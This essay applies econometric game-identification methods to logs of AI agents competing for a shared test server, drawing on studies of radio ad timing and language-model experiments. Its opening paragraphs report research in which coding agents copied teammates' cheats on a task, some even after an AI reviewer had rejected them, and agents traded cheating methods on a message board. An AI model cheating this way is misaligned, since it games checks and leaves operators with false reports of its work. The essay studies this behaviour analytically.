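Vaid's agents influenced one another, but the task's rules gave them no reason to. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem, and the system accepted or rejected its submission based on its own code. A teammate's cheating therefore didn't change what an agent could gain by cheating, so g equals l and the interaction effect is zero. An analyst who saw only the agents' choices might still find that they matched and mistake the game for a stag hunt.

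The record could have influenced the agents in at least two ways, by showing them a method that worked and by suggesting that the system tolerated cheating. The evidence supports both. When Vaid added a note that auditors had later overturned the approval, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

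Some of the influence may not have been social. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Agents may also value conforming, which would create an interaction in their own goals, but most of the effect can be explained without that.

To tell whether A is imitating B or responding to B's effect on its payoffs, the operator could show A the choice of an agent on an unrelated server, which can't affect A's test runs. If A follows that agent as readily as it follows B, imitation is the more likely explanation. If A responds only to B, it is probably reacting to the payoffs on the shared test server.

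Without such an experiment, it can be hard to tell whether agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used a shared message board to exchange ways of cheating on a task. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Comparing them with agents that never found it would therefore exaggerate the board's influence.

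## Telling coordination from anti-coordination

In the coin-toss experiment on the test server, A grabbed more often after seeing B grab than after seeing B hold back. If A was responding to payoffs, its interaction effect, l − g, is positive. The effect would be negative if A had grabbed less often after seeing B grab.

| Game from the first section | g | l | Interaction effect, l − g |
|---|---|---|---|
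| Stag hunt | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Chicken | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Deadlock | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Harmony | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The effect is positive in every stag hunt and negative in every game of chicken. It can have either sign in the other three games. For example, a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and l = 2 has an effect of +1.

Often the analyst can't run an experiment and has only a log of hours in which neither agent saw the other's choice in time to react. *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information* (de Paula and Tang, 2012) gives a test that can find the sign of the interaction from such a log without assuming a formula for the payoffs.

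### The model

With two agents, A's gain from grabbing in a given hour is

g + (l − g) × b − e,

where b is 1 if B grabs and 0 if it doesn't. The last term, e, is A's private signal, meaning anything that affects A's payoff in that hour and that only A knows, such as how badly its user needs the results. B has a private signal too. The values of g and l can depend on circumstances that both agents and the analyst can see, such as the workload.

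The test assumes that, once we hold the visible circumstances fixed, A's private signal contains no information about B's. A therefore expects B to grab with the same probability, q, whatever A's own signal is, and A grabs whenever e is below g + (l − g) × q. When q is higher, A grabs more often if the interaction effect is positive and less often if it is negative.

An equilibrium in this model is a pair of probabilities, each a best response to the other, and there may be several. Suppose that the natural logarithm of the odds of grabbing equals the expected gain, as in an earlier example. In a stag hunt with g = −2.4 and l = 2.7, both agents grabbing in 90% of hours is then an equilibrium. The expected gain is 0.1 × (−2.4) + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.19, which matches odds of 9 to 1. Both agents grabbing in 20% of hours is another. (There is a third at about 35%, but it is unstable.)

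### Why the correlation has the right sign

Within any one equilibrium, the two agents choose independently because their signals are independent. If each grabs in 90% of hours, both grab in 81%. The covariance (the frequency of both grabbing minus the product of the two agents' frequencies) is therefore zero.

Now suppose the log covers many servers, half of them in each equilibrium:

| | A grabs | B grabs | Both grab |
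|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in the high equilibrium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Servers in the low equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| All servers | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.425 |

The product of the separate frequencies is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so the covariance is 0.425 − 0.3025 = +0.1225.

In a game of chicken with g = 3.2 and l = −1.9, the stable equilibria are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). Both agents grab in 18% of hours at either equilibrium. If half the servers are at each, each agent again grabs in 55% of hours overall, and the covariance is 0.18 − 0.55² = −0.1225.

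The covariance has the same sign as the interaction effect with other numbers too, because A grabs more in the equilibria where B grabs more if the effect is positive, and less if it is negative. So a nonzero covariance shows that the log contains more than one equilibrium, and its sign gives the sign of the interaction effect. With one hour from each of 100 servers, the standard error would be about 0.025, so a covariance of 0.12 would be easy to detect.

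### When the test is silent

If every server is in the same equilibrium, the covariance is zero regardless of the interaction effect. This should happen in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With g = 2, l = 1 and the same noise, the only equilibrium has both agents grabbing in 77% of hours. The test is also uninformative if the log covers a single server that has settled into one pattern, or if one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ, because two such agents have only one equilibrium.

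A clear result, however, is more informative than the sign alone. If the private signals average zero and have a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, two identical agents with a positive interaction effect can have several equilibria only if g is negative and l is positive, as in a stag hunt. A negative covariance is slightly weaker evidence of chicken. For example, a game with g = 6.6 and l = 0.1 isn't chicken, but under the noise used above it has equilibria at about (0.69, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.69).

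Zero covariance is more informative if the agents know each other's payoffs, for instance because they can see each other's queues and deadlines. Kline (2016), in a supplement to *The empirical content of games with bounded regressors*, shows that the sign rule still holds in that case, and that zero covariance then means there is no interaction effect. This requires the two agents' payoffs to be independent, and each agent's best choice to depend at least sometimes on what the other does.

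With three or more agents, the analyst compares each agent's choice with the number of others that grab. The result can differ between agents in the same game. The working-paper version, de Paula and Tang (2011), gives an example where one player chooses the action 6% of the time in both equilibria, while the other two swap between 78% and 1%. In simulations with 1,000 plays each, the test always gave the correct negative sign for the two players that swap, and was inconclusive for the constant player about 89% of the time.

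### Radio commercials

The main application is to the timing of radio commercials. Sweeting (2008) had already studied this with a different method in *The Strategic Timing Incentives of Commercial Radio Stations*. Listeners often change station when a commercial comes on, so advertisers would like every station to take its break at the same time. Stations might prefer to take their breaks at different times, because their ratings measured average audience and a station playing music during a rival's break picks up some of the rival's listeners.

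Sweeting used logs of 1,091 music stations in 144 US markets, covering the first five weekdays of each month in 2001. Commercial breaks bunched at the same minutes across the country, but this was weak evidence of coordination because stations everywhere avoided the quarter-hours due to how the ratings company counted listeners. The differences between markets in when breaks bunched were stronger evidence. Between 5 and 6 pm on 30 October, breaks in both Orlando and Rochester had three peaks, but at noticeably different minutes. A nationwide cause can't easily explain that difference, whereas stations that want to match could settle on different times in different markets.

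Sweeting then assumed a formula for payoffs and estimated how strongly stations wanted to match when choosing between breaks at 50 and 55 minutes past the hour. In the simplest version of the full model, the incentive was 3.3 at 4–5 pm and 3.4 at 5–6 pm, compared with 1.8 at noon and 0.5 at 9 pm. When the incentive could vary between markets, its average at 4–5 pm was 0.04 in the 49 largest markets, 1.34 in the next 50 and 2.9 in the rest. Both patterns make sense, because drivers are especially quick to change station, and in a small market fewer stations have to match before a listener can't avoid the breaks by switching.

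The estimates also show how much the test can miss. Suppose 60% of stations take a break at one of the two times. With an incentive of 3, a station's probability of choosing :55 rises by 72 percentage points if all the others move from :50 to :55, but there is only one equilibrium, in which stations choose the two times equally often. Several equilibria appear only when the incentive reaches about 3.35.

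De Paula and Tang checked these findings without Sweeting's formula, using the three largest stations in each market. The stations' choices were positively correlated at 4–5 pm and 5–6 pm, and the result was significant for all three stations. The correlation was not significant at noon or 9 pm. When they split the markets by size, only the smallest third gave significant results, again in the two rush hours.

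This agreement is good evidence, though probably weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The test counted each day in each market as a separate play, which gave about 6,500 plays for each hour of the day. But Sweeting found that stations in a market seemed to keep to one equilibrium all year. If so, the data contain closer to 144 independent cases.

Another objection is that markets may differ in their payoffs instead of their equilibria. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, notes that either kind of hidden difference can produce correlated choices. An unrecorded difference in workload would do the same on the test servers. Sweeting's best answer to this objection is that the pattern was strongest at the hours and in the markets where one would expect it from listeners' behaviour.

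### Groups of language models

Experiments can avoid that problem by starting every group in the same conditions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of 24 copies of Llama 3 70B played a game that rewards agents for choosing the same name as a partner, so the interaction effect is known to be positive. With the names F and J, 24 of 40 groups settled on F. If the other 16 settled on J, the covariance between two agents in the same group is 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24, and the test correctly indicates a positive effect. With the names Q and M, all 40 groups settled on M, so the covariance is zero and the test is inconclusive, even though the rules are the same.

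According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), simulations based on models' measured behavior show that above a certain group size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The threshold ranges from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words they choose between.

Copies of one model also tend to violate the assumption of independent signals, because they can share noise as well as lasting habits. For example, two copies that read the same ambiguous status message will probably misread it in the same way. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2016), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, prove that if signals may be correlated, almost any pattern of choices also fits agents that decide separately and don't affect each other.

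Shared noise can even reverse the sign of the covariance. Suppose two agents are playing chicken, and they grab with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4 on half the servers and 0.4 and 0.7 on the other half. Each agent grabs 55% of the time overall, so the covariance is the rate at which both grab minus 0.55², or 0.3025. If the agents act independently on each server, both grab in 28% of hours and the covariance is −0.0225. If shared misreadings raise that rate to 34%, the covariance becomes +0.0375, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the agents want to match.

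### Comparing different hours

One repair is to pair A's choice in one hour with B's choice in a different hour on the same server. If misreadings in the two hours are unrelated, the shared noise drops out:

| | Same hour | Different hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both grab | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Product of separate frequencies | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |
| Covariance | +0.0375 | −0.0225 |

This method works only if the server stays in one equilibrium between the two hours. De Paula and Tang applied it to the radio data by pairing the largest station's choice with the second station's choice a day earlier and the third's two days earlier. They still found evidence of several equilibria in both rush hours, but no such evidence at noon or 9 pm.

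Lasting differences between servers still affect the covariance when the analyst compares different hours. In the earlier shared-model example, where both agents on a server grab in either 90% or 10% of hours, the covariance is +0.16 whether the analyst compares the same hour or different ones. A follow-up paper, *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (de Paula and Tang, 2020), acknowledges that hidden factors that persist over time defeat this comparison and develops a more complicated test for that case. For agent logs, the simpler precaution is to compare only servers whose agents have the same model, prompt and workload.

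### Events that affect only one agent

The other fix uses the one-sided events described earlier, such as a deadline for B's user that A knows about but that doesn't change A's own work. De Paula and Tang's method pools hours in which A's circumstances are the same but B's differ. B's probability of grabbing then varies across those hours even if each situation has only one equilibrium, and the covariance between the agents' choices has the sign of A's interaction effect. The test can therefore find that sign without multiple equilibria, but it still assumes independent signals.

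If A and B are copies of one model, it is safer to ignore B's choices and compare how often A grabs with and without the deadline. The deadline comes from B's user, so it should be unrelated to any noise the copies share. Liu and colleagues show more generally that variables affecting only one player can be used to distinguish real interaction from correlated signals.

In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 2 and l = 1, suppose a deadline adds 3 runs to B's gain from grabbing. With the same noise as before, B grabs in 99% of hours instead of 77%. A expects this and grabs in 73% instead of 77%. A's drop reveals a negative interaction effect in a game where the original test finds nothing. But it would take roughly 900 hours with the deadline and 900 without before the 95% interval excluded zero. A negative effect also wouldn't show that the game is chicken, since it occurs in this prisoner's dilemma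 too.

Where such events are rare, the operator can create them, for example by cutting B's quota in randomly chosen hours and telling A.

For most agent logs, using events of this kind is the better fix. It works when every server has settled into the same pattern, and lasting habits don't distort the results if the events are randomly timed. Comparing different hours needs no special records, so it is a sensible first check when the log covers many similar servers.

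### The procedure

1. Keep the hours in which both agents had tests to run and neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Code grabbing as 1 and holding back as 0.
2. Group together servers with the same models, prompts and workload. If the two agents on a server are interchangeable, toss a coin to decide which is A. Otherwise a label such as "the agent that started first" might always pick out the one that grabs, which would hide an anti-coordination pattern.
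3. On each server separately, check whether the agents' choices in the same hour are correlated. Sweeting did this for pairs of stations in the same market, and about 5% of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, as chance would produce. A much higher share suggests shared noise, a leak of information between the agents, or a server that switches between equilibria.
4. Within each group of similar servers, pair A's choice in one hour with B's in another, far enough apart for any shared noise to have passed. Subtract the product of the separate frequencies from the frequency with which both grab.
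5. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole servers, not hours. With more than two agents, test each one and adjust for the number of tests.
6. If the interval excludes zero, look for differences between the servers that could explain the result. If there are none, a positive covariance indicates coordination and a negative one anti-coordination.
7. If the interval includes zero, draw no conclusion about the sign. Find or create events that affect only B, and compare how often A grabs with and without them. Then do the same for A's events and B's choices, because the two agents' interaction effects may differ.

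## Estimating payoffs from choices

A negative interaction effect, l − g, is consistent with both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, so naming the game requires separate estimates of g and l. To get these from a log of choices, an analyst needs a model of how payoffs determine the agents' choices. The analyst then looks for the payoffs that best fit the log. Economists call this approach structural estimation. The main methods differ in what they assume an agent knows and expects about the others, and a wrong assumption can lead the analyst to name the wrong game. None of these methods can show whether R exceeds P.

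### When each agent's situation is private

Suppose each agent knows how urgent its own work is, but not how urgent the other's is. For this case de Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, describes a two-step method that Bajari, Hong, Krainer and Nekipelov proposed in 2010. If q is the probability that B grabs, and the noise has the same form as in earlier examples, then

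ln(odds that A grabs) = (1 − q) × g + q × l,

where g and l are in units of the noise. The two steps are:

1. In each situation, measure how often B grabs, and use this as q. This assumes that A's expectations about B are correct.
2. Find the g and l that best fit A's log-odds of grabbing across the situations.

The log must include at least two situations in which q differs but A's own payoffs don't. Suppose B grabs in 20% of ordinary hours and in 80% of hours when its user has a deadline. A knows about the deadlines, and they don't affect its own work. A grabs in 65% of ordinary hours and 35% of deadline hours. The natural logarithm of 65/35 is 0.62, so

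0.8g + 0.2l = 0.62

0.2g + 0.8l = −0.62.

The solution is g ≈ 1.03 and l ≈ −1.03, so the game is chicken. With 100 hours of each kind, the 95% intervals are about 0.5 to 1.6 for g and −1.6 to −0.5 for l, so we can be fairly confident in that classification. With 25 hours of each kind, the interval for g would be about −0.1 to 2.2, and the game might not be chicken.

The operator can convert these numbers into test runs by charging a known fee. Suppose the fee for grabbing is equivalent to 1 run, and A's rate in ordinary hours falls from 65% to 53% while B's stays at 20%. A's log-odds fall by 0.5, so one unit of noise is worth 2 runs and g is about 2.1 runs.

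If A's expectations about B are wrong, the label can easily be wrong too. Suppose A had grabbed in 75% of ordinary hours and 60% of deadline hours. If we assume A correctly expected B to grab in 20% of ordinary hours and 80% of deadline hours, the same calculation gives g ≈ 1.3 and l ≈ 0.2, which means a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. But if A expected 30% and 50%, it gives g ≈ 2.1 and l ≈ −1.3, which means chicken. An operator can reduce this risk by telling A how often B has grabbed in similar hours.

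Pooling data from servers that have settled into different equilibria can also mislead, because the average rates may not fit even the true payoffs. In the previous section's game of chicken, with g = 3.2 and l = −1.9, A grabs in 90% of hours and B in 20% on half the servers, and the rates are swapped on the other half. Each agent therefore grabs in 55% of hours on average, but the true payoffs predict that A should grab in 60% of hours when B grabs in 55%.

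Working server by server fixes this, provided the payoffs are the same on every server. A grabs 90% of the time when q = 0.2 and 20% of the time when q = 0.9, and solving the two resulting equations gives g ≈ 3.2 and l ≈ −1.9. Several equilibria therefore help, because they supply the variation in q that the method needs. Economists often see each market only once, so they must assume that similar markets are in the same equilibrium. De Paula considers this reasonable where the players share norms and conventions. An operator with hundreds of hours of data from each server doesn't need the assumption.

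If grabbing now affects the queue later, A's expected gain must include the effects in those later hours. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes the same two steps for that case, though the simplest version then doesn't make full use of the data.

For larger groups, an analyst can run a logistic regression of each agent's choice on the choices of the others. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) applies this method to networks of language models, with the answers of an agent's neighbours among the inputs. Honorio and Ortiz analysed Senate votes with a version that sets weak influences to zero. An agent that imitates others can produce the same regression results as one whose payoffs depend on their choices, so the analyst has to run the tests for imitation first.

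### When agents know each other's payoffs

Agents that share a server can sometimes see each other's queues and deadlines. Each then knows the other's payoffs for that hour, including the part that looks like noise to the analyst. Bresnahan and Reiss developed a model for this situation around 1990 to study which firms enter a market. In their model, A's gain from grabbing on the test server is g plus A's noise if B holds back, and l plus the same noise if B grabs. The model assumes that the agents' choices in each hour form an equilibrium of that hour's game.

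Some hours have two equilibria. In chicken, for example, either agent could be the one that grabs, and the model doesn't predict which. Bresnahan and Reiss avoided the problem by counting how many players enter. If the interaction effect is negative for both agents, all the equilibria in a given hour have the same number of agents grabbing (leaving out equilibria in which agents randomise). With F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and independent noise,

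share of hours in which neither grabs = F(−g)²

share of hours in which both grab = F(l)².

If neither agent grabs in 7.2% of hours and both grab in another 7.2%, then F(−g) and F(l) are both 0.27, so g = 1 and l = −1. The analyst must already know that the interaction effect is negative, which the tests in the previous section can establish.

Counting doesn't work in a stag hunt, because "both grab" and "neither grabs" can be equilibria in the same hour. In 2003 Tamer showed that it is still possible to put bounds on the payoffs without assuming anything about which equilibrium the players choose. Ciliberto and Tamer used such bounds in 2009 to study which airlines serve which routes. A simple set of bounds comes from Koh (2022), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*. It relies on the fact that an outcome can't occur more often than it is an equilibrium:

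| Outcome | Largest possible share of hours |
|---|---|
| Neither grabs | F(−g)² |
| Both grab | F(l)² |
| Only A grabs | F(g) × F(−l) |
| Only B grabs | F(g) × F(−l) |

For example, "only A grabs" is an equilibrium if A prefers to grab when B holds back (probability F(g)) and B prefers to hold back when A grabs (probability F(−l)).

For the log in which exactly one agent usually grabs, with A and B doing so equally often, these inequalities put g between 0.34 and 1, and l between −1 and −0.34. These bounds are looser than the counting method's because the inequalities leave out some of what the model implies. But every pair of values in those ranges makes the game chicken, so the analyst can identify the game without knowing its payoffs precisely.

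Suppose both agents grab in 90% of hours, neither does in 8%, only A does in 1% and only B does in 1%. The inequalities put l between 2.9 and 4.3, which rules out chicken and harmony, but g could be between −1.4 and 0.9. If g is negative, the game is a stag hunt, and assuring each agent that the other will hold back may be enough. If g is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and assurance won't help. More hours of the same kind wouldn't show whether g is positive or negative, because the range doesn't come from sampling error.

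Sampling error widens the range further. To allow for it, Koh replaces each observed share with the lower end of a confidence interval. In a log of 100 hours, "only A grabs" would occur in a single hour, so the lower end of its interval would be close to zero and the data would put almost no lower limit on g.

The best way to narrow the bounds is to find hours in which one agent's choice is certain. A's log-odds of grabbing equal g if the operator cuts B's quota so far that B can't grab, and l if the operator makes B grab every hour. Economists usually have to look for situations that come close to this. De Paula reports that Ciliberto and Tamer found that a long distance between airports strongly discourages Southwest Airlines from serving a route but mildly encourages traditional carriers. On long routes, an analyst can therefore study the traditional carriers' choices with less concern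 about what Southwest will do.

These methods can fail badly when agents miscoordinate. Suppose two agents are playing chicken with g = 1 and l = −1, with no noise in their payoffs, and each grabs at random in half of the hours. All four outcomes then occur 25% of the time. The only values that satisfy Koh's inequalities are g = 0 and l = 0, so the agents appear not to care what they do. Random grabbing at this rate is an equilibrium of the game, but the method covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

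### When agents are still learning

An agent that is new to a server may not have worked out its best choice yet. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that an agent has low regret. Regret is the extra payoff per hour that the agent would have received by making the best single choice every hour, given what the others did. Many simple learning algorithms achieve low regret over time, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one an agent uses.

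On the test server, always grabbing would have gained A an extra g in each hour when neither agent grabbed, and an extra l in each hour when only B did. Always holding back would have cost A g in each hour when only A grabbed, and l in each hour when both did. If A's regret is at most ε, then

(share of hours neither grabs) × g + (share only B grabs) × l ≤ ε

(share only A grabs) × g + (share both grab) × l ≥ −ε.

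Suppose only A grabs in 40% of hours, only B in 40%, both in 10% and neither in 10%. With zero regret, the conditions are 0.1g + 0.4l ≤ 0 and 0.4g + 0.1l ≥ 0. Apart from g = l = 0, every solution has a positive g and a negative l, with g between a quarter and four times the size of l. The game is therefore chicken, and this conclusion doesn't assume an equilibrium or any particular kind of noise.

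Allowing some regret weakens this conclusion. If ε is 0.1 runs per hour, the conditions also admit every game in which g and l are both between −0.2 and 0.2 runs. The method can't identify a game whose incentives are small compared with the regret the analyst allows.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the idea to Bing, where advertisers bid for positions on the search results page. The unknown payoff was the value of a click to the advertiser. For each ad, they worked out which combinations of value and regret could explain a week of bids, then picked the value that required the least regret in proportion to the payoff. They studied nine accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, and so were probably using algorithms.

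Advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value on average. In each account, roughly 30% of the ads had almost no regret. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. The researchers think many of these ads were still in a learning phase. That is plausible, but large regret could also mean the model was wrong for those ads, and the researchers did not have the true values to check.

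Predicting later bids is a more convincing test. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, predicted bids on Bing better with methods based on low regret than with methods that assume an equilibrium. The low-regret methods did about as well as good machine-learning forecasts when conditions stayed the same, and significantly better when conditions changed. An operator who wants to know how agents will respond to a new rule needs predictions that stay accurate under such changes.

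Low regret is a poor assumption for agents that cooperate because they expect to meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 2, two agents that hold back every hour for fear of retaliation each have a regret of 2 runs per hour. An analyst who assumed low regret would conclude that g is zero or negative and mistake the game for harmony or a stag hunt. The method also assumes that payoffs stay fixed, so it makes sense to analyse deadline hours separately.

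### Inferring rewards from long sequences of actions

A coding agent may take dozens of actions in an hour, such as queuing or cancelling a job and checking the load, and each affects what it can do next. Reinforcement learning trains a program to take actions that earn a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and looks for a reward that would explain them.

Fu and colleagues do this for one agent at a time, treating the other agents' behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. They choose the reward function that minimises

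(highest total reward any behaviour could earn) − (total reward of the observed behaviour).

Setting every reward to zero would make this difference zero, so the method also has to set the size of the rewards. It needs full sequences of each agent's actions and the system's states, plus a way to simulate what would have happened after other actions.

The method reproduces behaviour well. In one test, an agent tried to reach a target while an opponent tried to keep it away. Players trained on the inferred rewards had a regret of 0.067 under the real rewards, compared with 0.011 for the original players and 41.3 for random play.

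It is much worse at identifying the game. In the game of chicken described earlier, rewards that ignored the other player's choice fitted the observed behaviour perfectly, so nothing in the data showed that anything was missing. In the simulated auctions, bidding based on the more flexible rewards earned about as much against new opponents as copying the old bidding strategy unchanged (0.366 against 0.386, well within the variation between runs). The main reason to infer rewards is to predict behaviour after something changes, and the flexible rewards had no advantage in this test.

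Single-number rewards worked well in those auctions. The equivalent on the test server would be a reward with two or three parameters, such as a value for each completed run and a penalty for each hour of waiting. Such a simple reward helps only if the agents' real goals have roughly that form.

### Estimates for language models

Researchers have recently begun to estimate payoffs from language models' choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas. Each model played with a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. This largely removes the problem of wrong expectations, because the analyst knows what the model was told to expect.

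The researchers varied the payoffs across 500 scenarios per game. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and an environmental outcome. At the same time, they estimated five ways of departing from the best choice: noise, discounting later rounds, looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. Estimating these together matters because a low contribution to a shared pot might mean that a model gives no weight to its partner's payoff, or that it didn't look far enough ahead.

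When the prompt gave no priorities, the models put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in any of the games. But in 15 separate tests where they chose between fixed outcomes, the same models weighted both players' payoffs about equally. Predictions based on those tests consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in the last round of the games. A model's answers to questions about its preferences are therefore not a reliable source for g and l.

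Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, which provides a check on the method. The intended and estimated weights had correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. But the same instruction could have different effects in different games. When models were told to value only the environment, their estimated weight on it averaged 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. The models fitted to one game still had some predictive value in another, but payoffs estimated on one task may not hold on the next.

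Outside such experiments, the analyst usually doesn't know what an agent expects. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four models make a single choice in each of the 144 games of Robinson and Goforth's grid. Two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1 behaved roughly as if the other player was equally likely to make either choice. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, behaved more like a player that anticipates the other's response. The researchers could read a model's own incentive from its internal activity, but could read the other player's no better than chance.

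The two-step method would give badly wrong payoffs for an agent that always assumes even odds. Suppose A is in a stag hunt with g = −1 and l = 3, and always expects B to grab half the time. Its expected gain from grabbing is then always 1, so it grabs in 73% of hours whether or not B has a deadline. An analyst who used B's actual rates of 20% and 80% would get g = 1 and l = 1, and call the game a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. The models that behaved this way are about two years old, and an agent with a long memory could learn B's habits. The result is still a good reason to find out what A expects before estimating its payoffs.

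Ferraz and colleagues also found that the three older models coordinated in only 17% to 33% of matched pairings in games with two equilibria, compared with 44% to 56% for GPT-OSS. This is a serious problem for methods that treat every outcome in a log as an equilibrium. The two versions of Qwen2.5 chose almost identically, but the internal signal of the incentive helped predict the choice, after controlling for the incentive itself, only in the instruction-tuned version. Models with the same estimated g and l may therefore reach their choices differently and might respond differently to a new prompt, which is a reason for caution about reusing estimates after an update.

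Published noise levels are also hard to reuse. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) estimates that choices become nearly random when the difference in value is below about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, both much older models. The paper converts these thresholds to precision parameters of 6.7 and 4.5, where a higher number means less noise. But precision depends on the payoffs the analyst assumes. If the analyst records every payoff as twice its true size, the estimated precision halves, even though the agent's behavior is the same.

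*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes such a case, in which its payoff formula for a bluffing game included a bonus that the game didn't award. The paper treats the resulting precision as a measure of fit, not of rationality, and doesn't compare it with human estimates. Estimating the noise from the same system is safer, ideally by repeating identical situations. Abels and colleagues did this by running 100 of their scenarios ten times each.

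### Choosing a method

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Typical failure | Fit to language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Agents have correct expectations and independent private noise | Choices in situations where q differs but the agent's own payoffs don't | Wrong expectations, or a mixture of equilibria | Reasonable if agents know each other's habits; poor for one-off encounters |
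| Counting and bounds | Agents know each other's payoffs, and every outcome is an equilibrium | How often each joint outcome occurs | The analyst mistakes miscoordination for an incentive | Poor for simultaneous choices; better if agents can see and revise their choices |
| Low regret | Agents do about as well as with the best fixed choice | Joint choices over a long period with stable payoffs | Cooperation sustained by repetition | Reasonable for agents with a memory and a stated goal |
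| Inverse reinforcement learning | Behaviour is close to the best possible under some reward | Full sequences of states and actions, and a simulator | Rewards that fail with new partners | Useful only if the reward has few parameters |

Copies of one model are a particular problem for the two-step method because they tend to share noise. Koh's bounds can allow for a shock that affects both agents, and the low-regret conditions don't require the agents' choices to be independent.

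Low regret is the best starting assumption for most agent logs because it requires assuming the least about what agents know. Whether agents actually have low regret seems to depend heavily on the prompt. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models gave units away even when this helped nobody, so their regret was large. Two of those four almost stopped once the prompt stated that only their own payoff mattered.

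The next step is to apply the two-step method to events that affect only one agent and check whether the signs of g and l stay the same. If they change, the analyst should report every label that remains possible instead of choosing the method that gives the neatest answer.

The operator can also test the estimates by predicting A's choices in a situation held back from the estimation. With g = 1.03 and l = −1.03, as in the worked example, A should grab in half of the hours when q is 0.5. The operator could set B's quota so that B grabs about half the time, tell A this, and watch for 100 hours. If A grabs in 70 of them, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the operator should recheck whether the game is chicken.

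## Repeated interaction and the case of prices

The estimates of g and l in the previous section treat each hour on the test server as a separate game. Agents that expect to meet again have a further reason to hold back, because if they grab now, the other agent may show less restraint later. This can change which game they are playing, even though the hourly payoffs stay the same.

### How another round changes the table

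Suppose A and B are in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and after every hour there is a 75% chance that they will share the server for another. On average they share it for 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 hours, including the present one. Each agent chooses a plan for the whole interaction. It can grab every hour, or it can hold back until the other agent grabs and then grab in every later hour. Game theorists call the second plan "grim trigger".

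Over four hours, two agents on grim trigger get 12 runs each, at 3 an hour. Two agents that always grab get 4 each, at 1 an hour. If A always grabs and B is on grim trigger, A gets 5 runs in the first hour and 1 in each of the other three, for a total of 8. B gets none in the first hour and 1 in each of the other three, for a total of 3.

| Expected totals | B on grim trigger | B always grabs |
|---|---|---|
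| A on grim trigger | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| A always grabs | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

In these totals, g = 8 − 12 = −4 and l = 4 − 3 = 1, so the choice between the two plans is a stag hunt. Grim trigger is the better plan for A if A thinks there is more than a 1/5 chance that B has also chosen grim trigger.

If m is the expected number of further hours (3 in this example), then

g over the whole relationship = g − m × (R − P).

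The value of l stays the same, because an agent playing grim trigger loses out to a constant grabber only in the first hour. With these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt when m exceeds 1, which happens when the chance of another hour is above 50%. If that chance is above 60%, grim trigger is also risk-dominant.

People don't reliably cooperate when these conditions hold. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that neither condition guaranteed high cooperation among experienced players.

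If both agents know which hour is the last, repetition should no longer encourage restraint. Both have reason to grab in the last hour, so restraint in the hour before brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier hour, back to the first. Repetition also can't help if the agents don't remember earlier hours or can't tell whom they are sharing with.

### Two labels for one log

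Suppose a log shows A and B holding back for 200 hours in a row. The hourly game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since either agent would gain 2 runs in any hour by grabbing. Choosing a plan for the whole relationship is a different game, a stag hunt, so both labels are correct.

The hourly label is more useful for decisions that shorten the relationship or break it up. If the operator clears the agents' memories every night, or pairs each agent with a new partner every hour, concern for the future no longer restrains them and they may start to grab. The label for the whole relationship is more useful when both agents are grabbing and the operator wants to know whether assurance could help. Assurance couldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but two agents with long memories might both start holding back if each believed that the other would.

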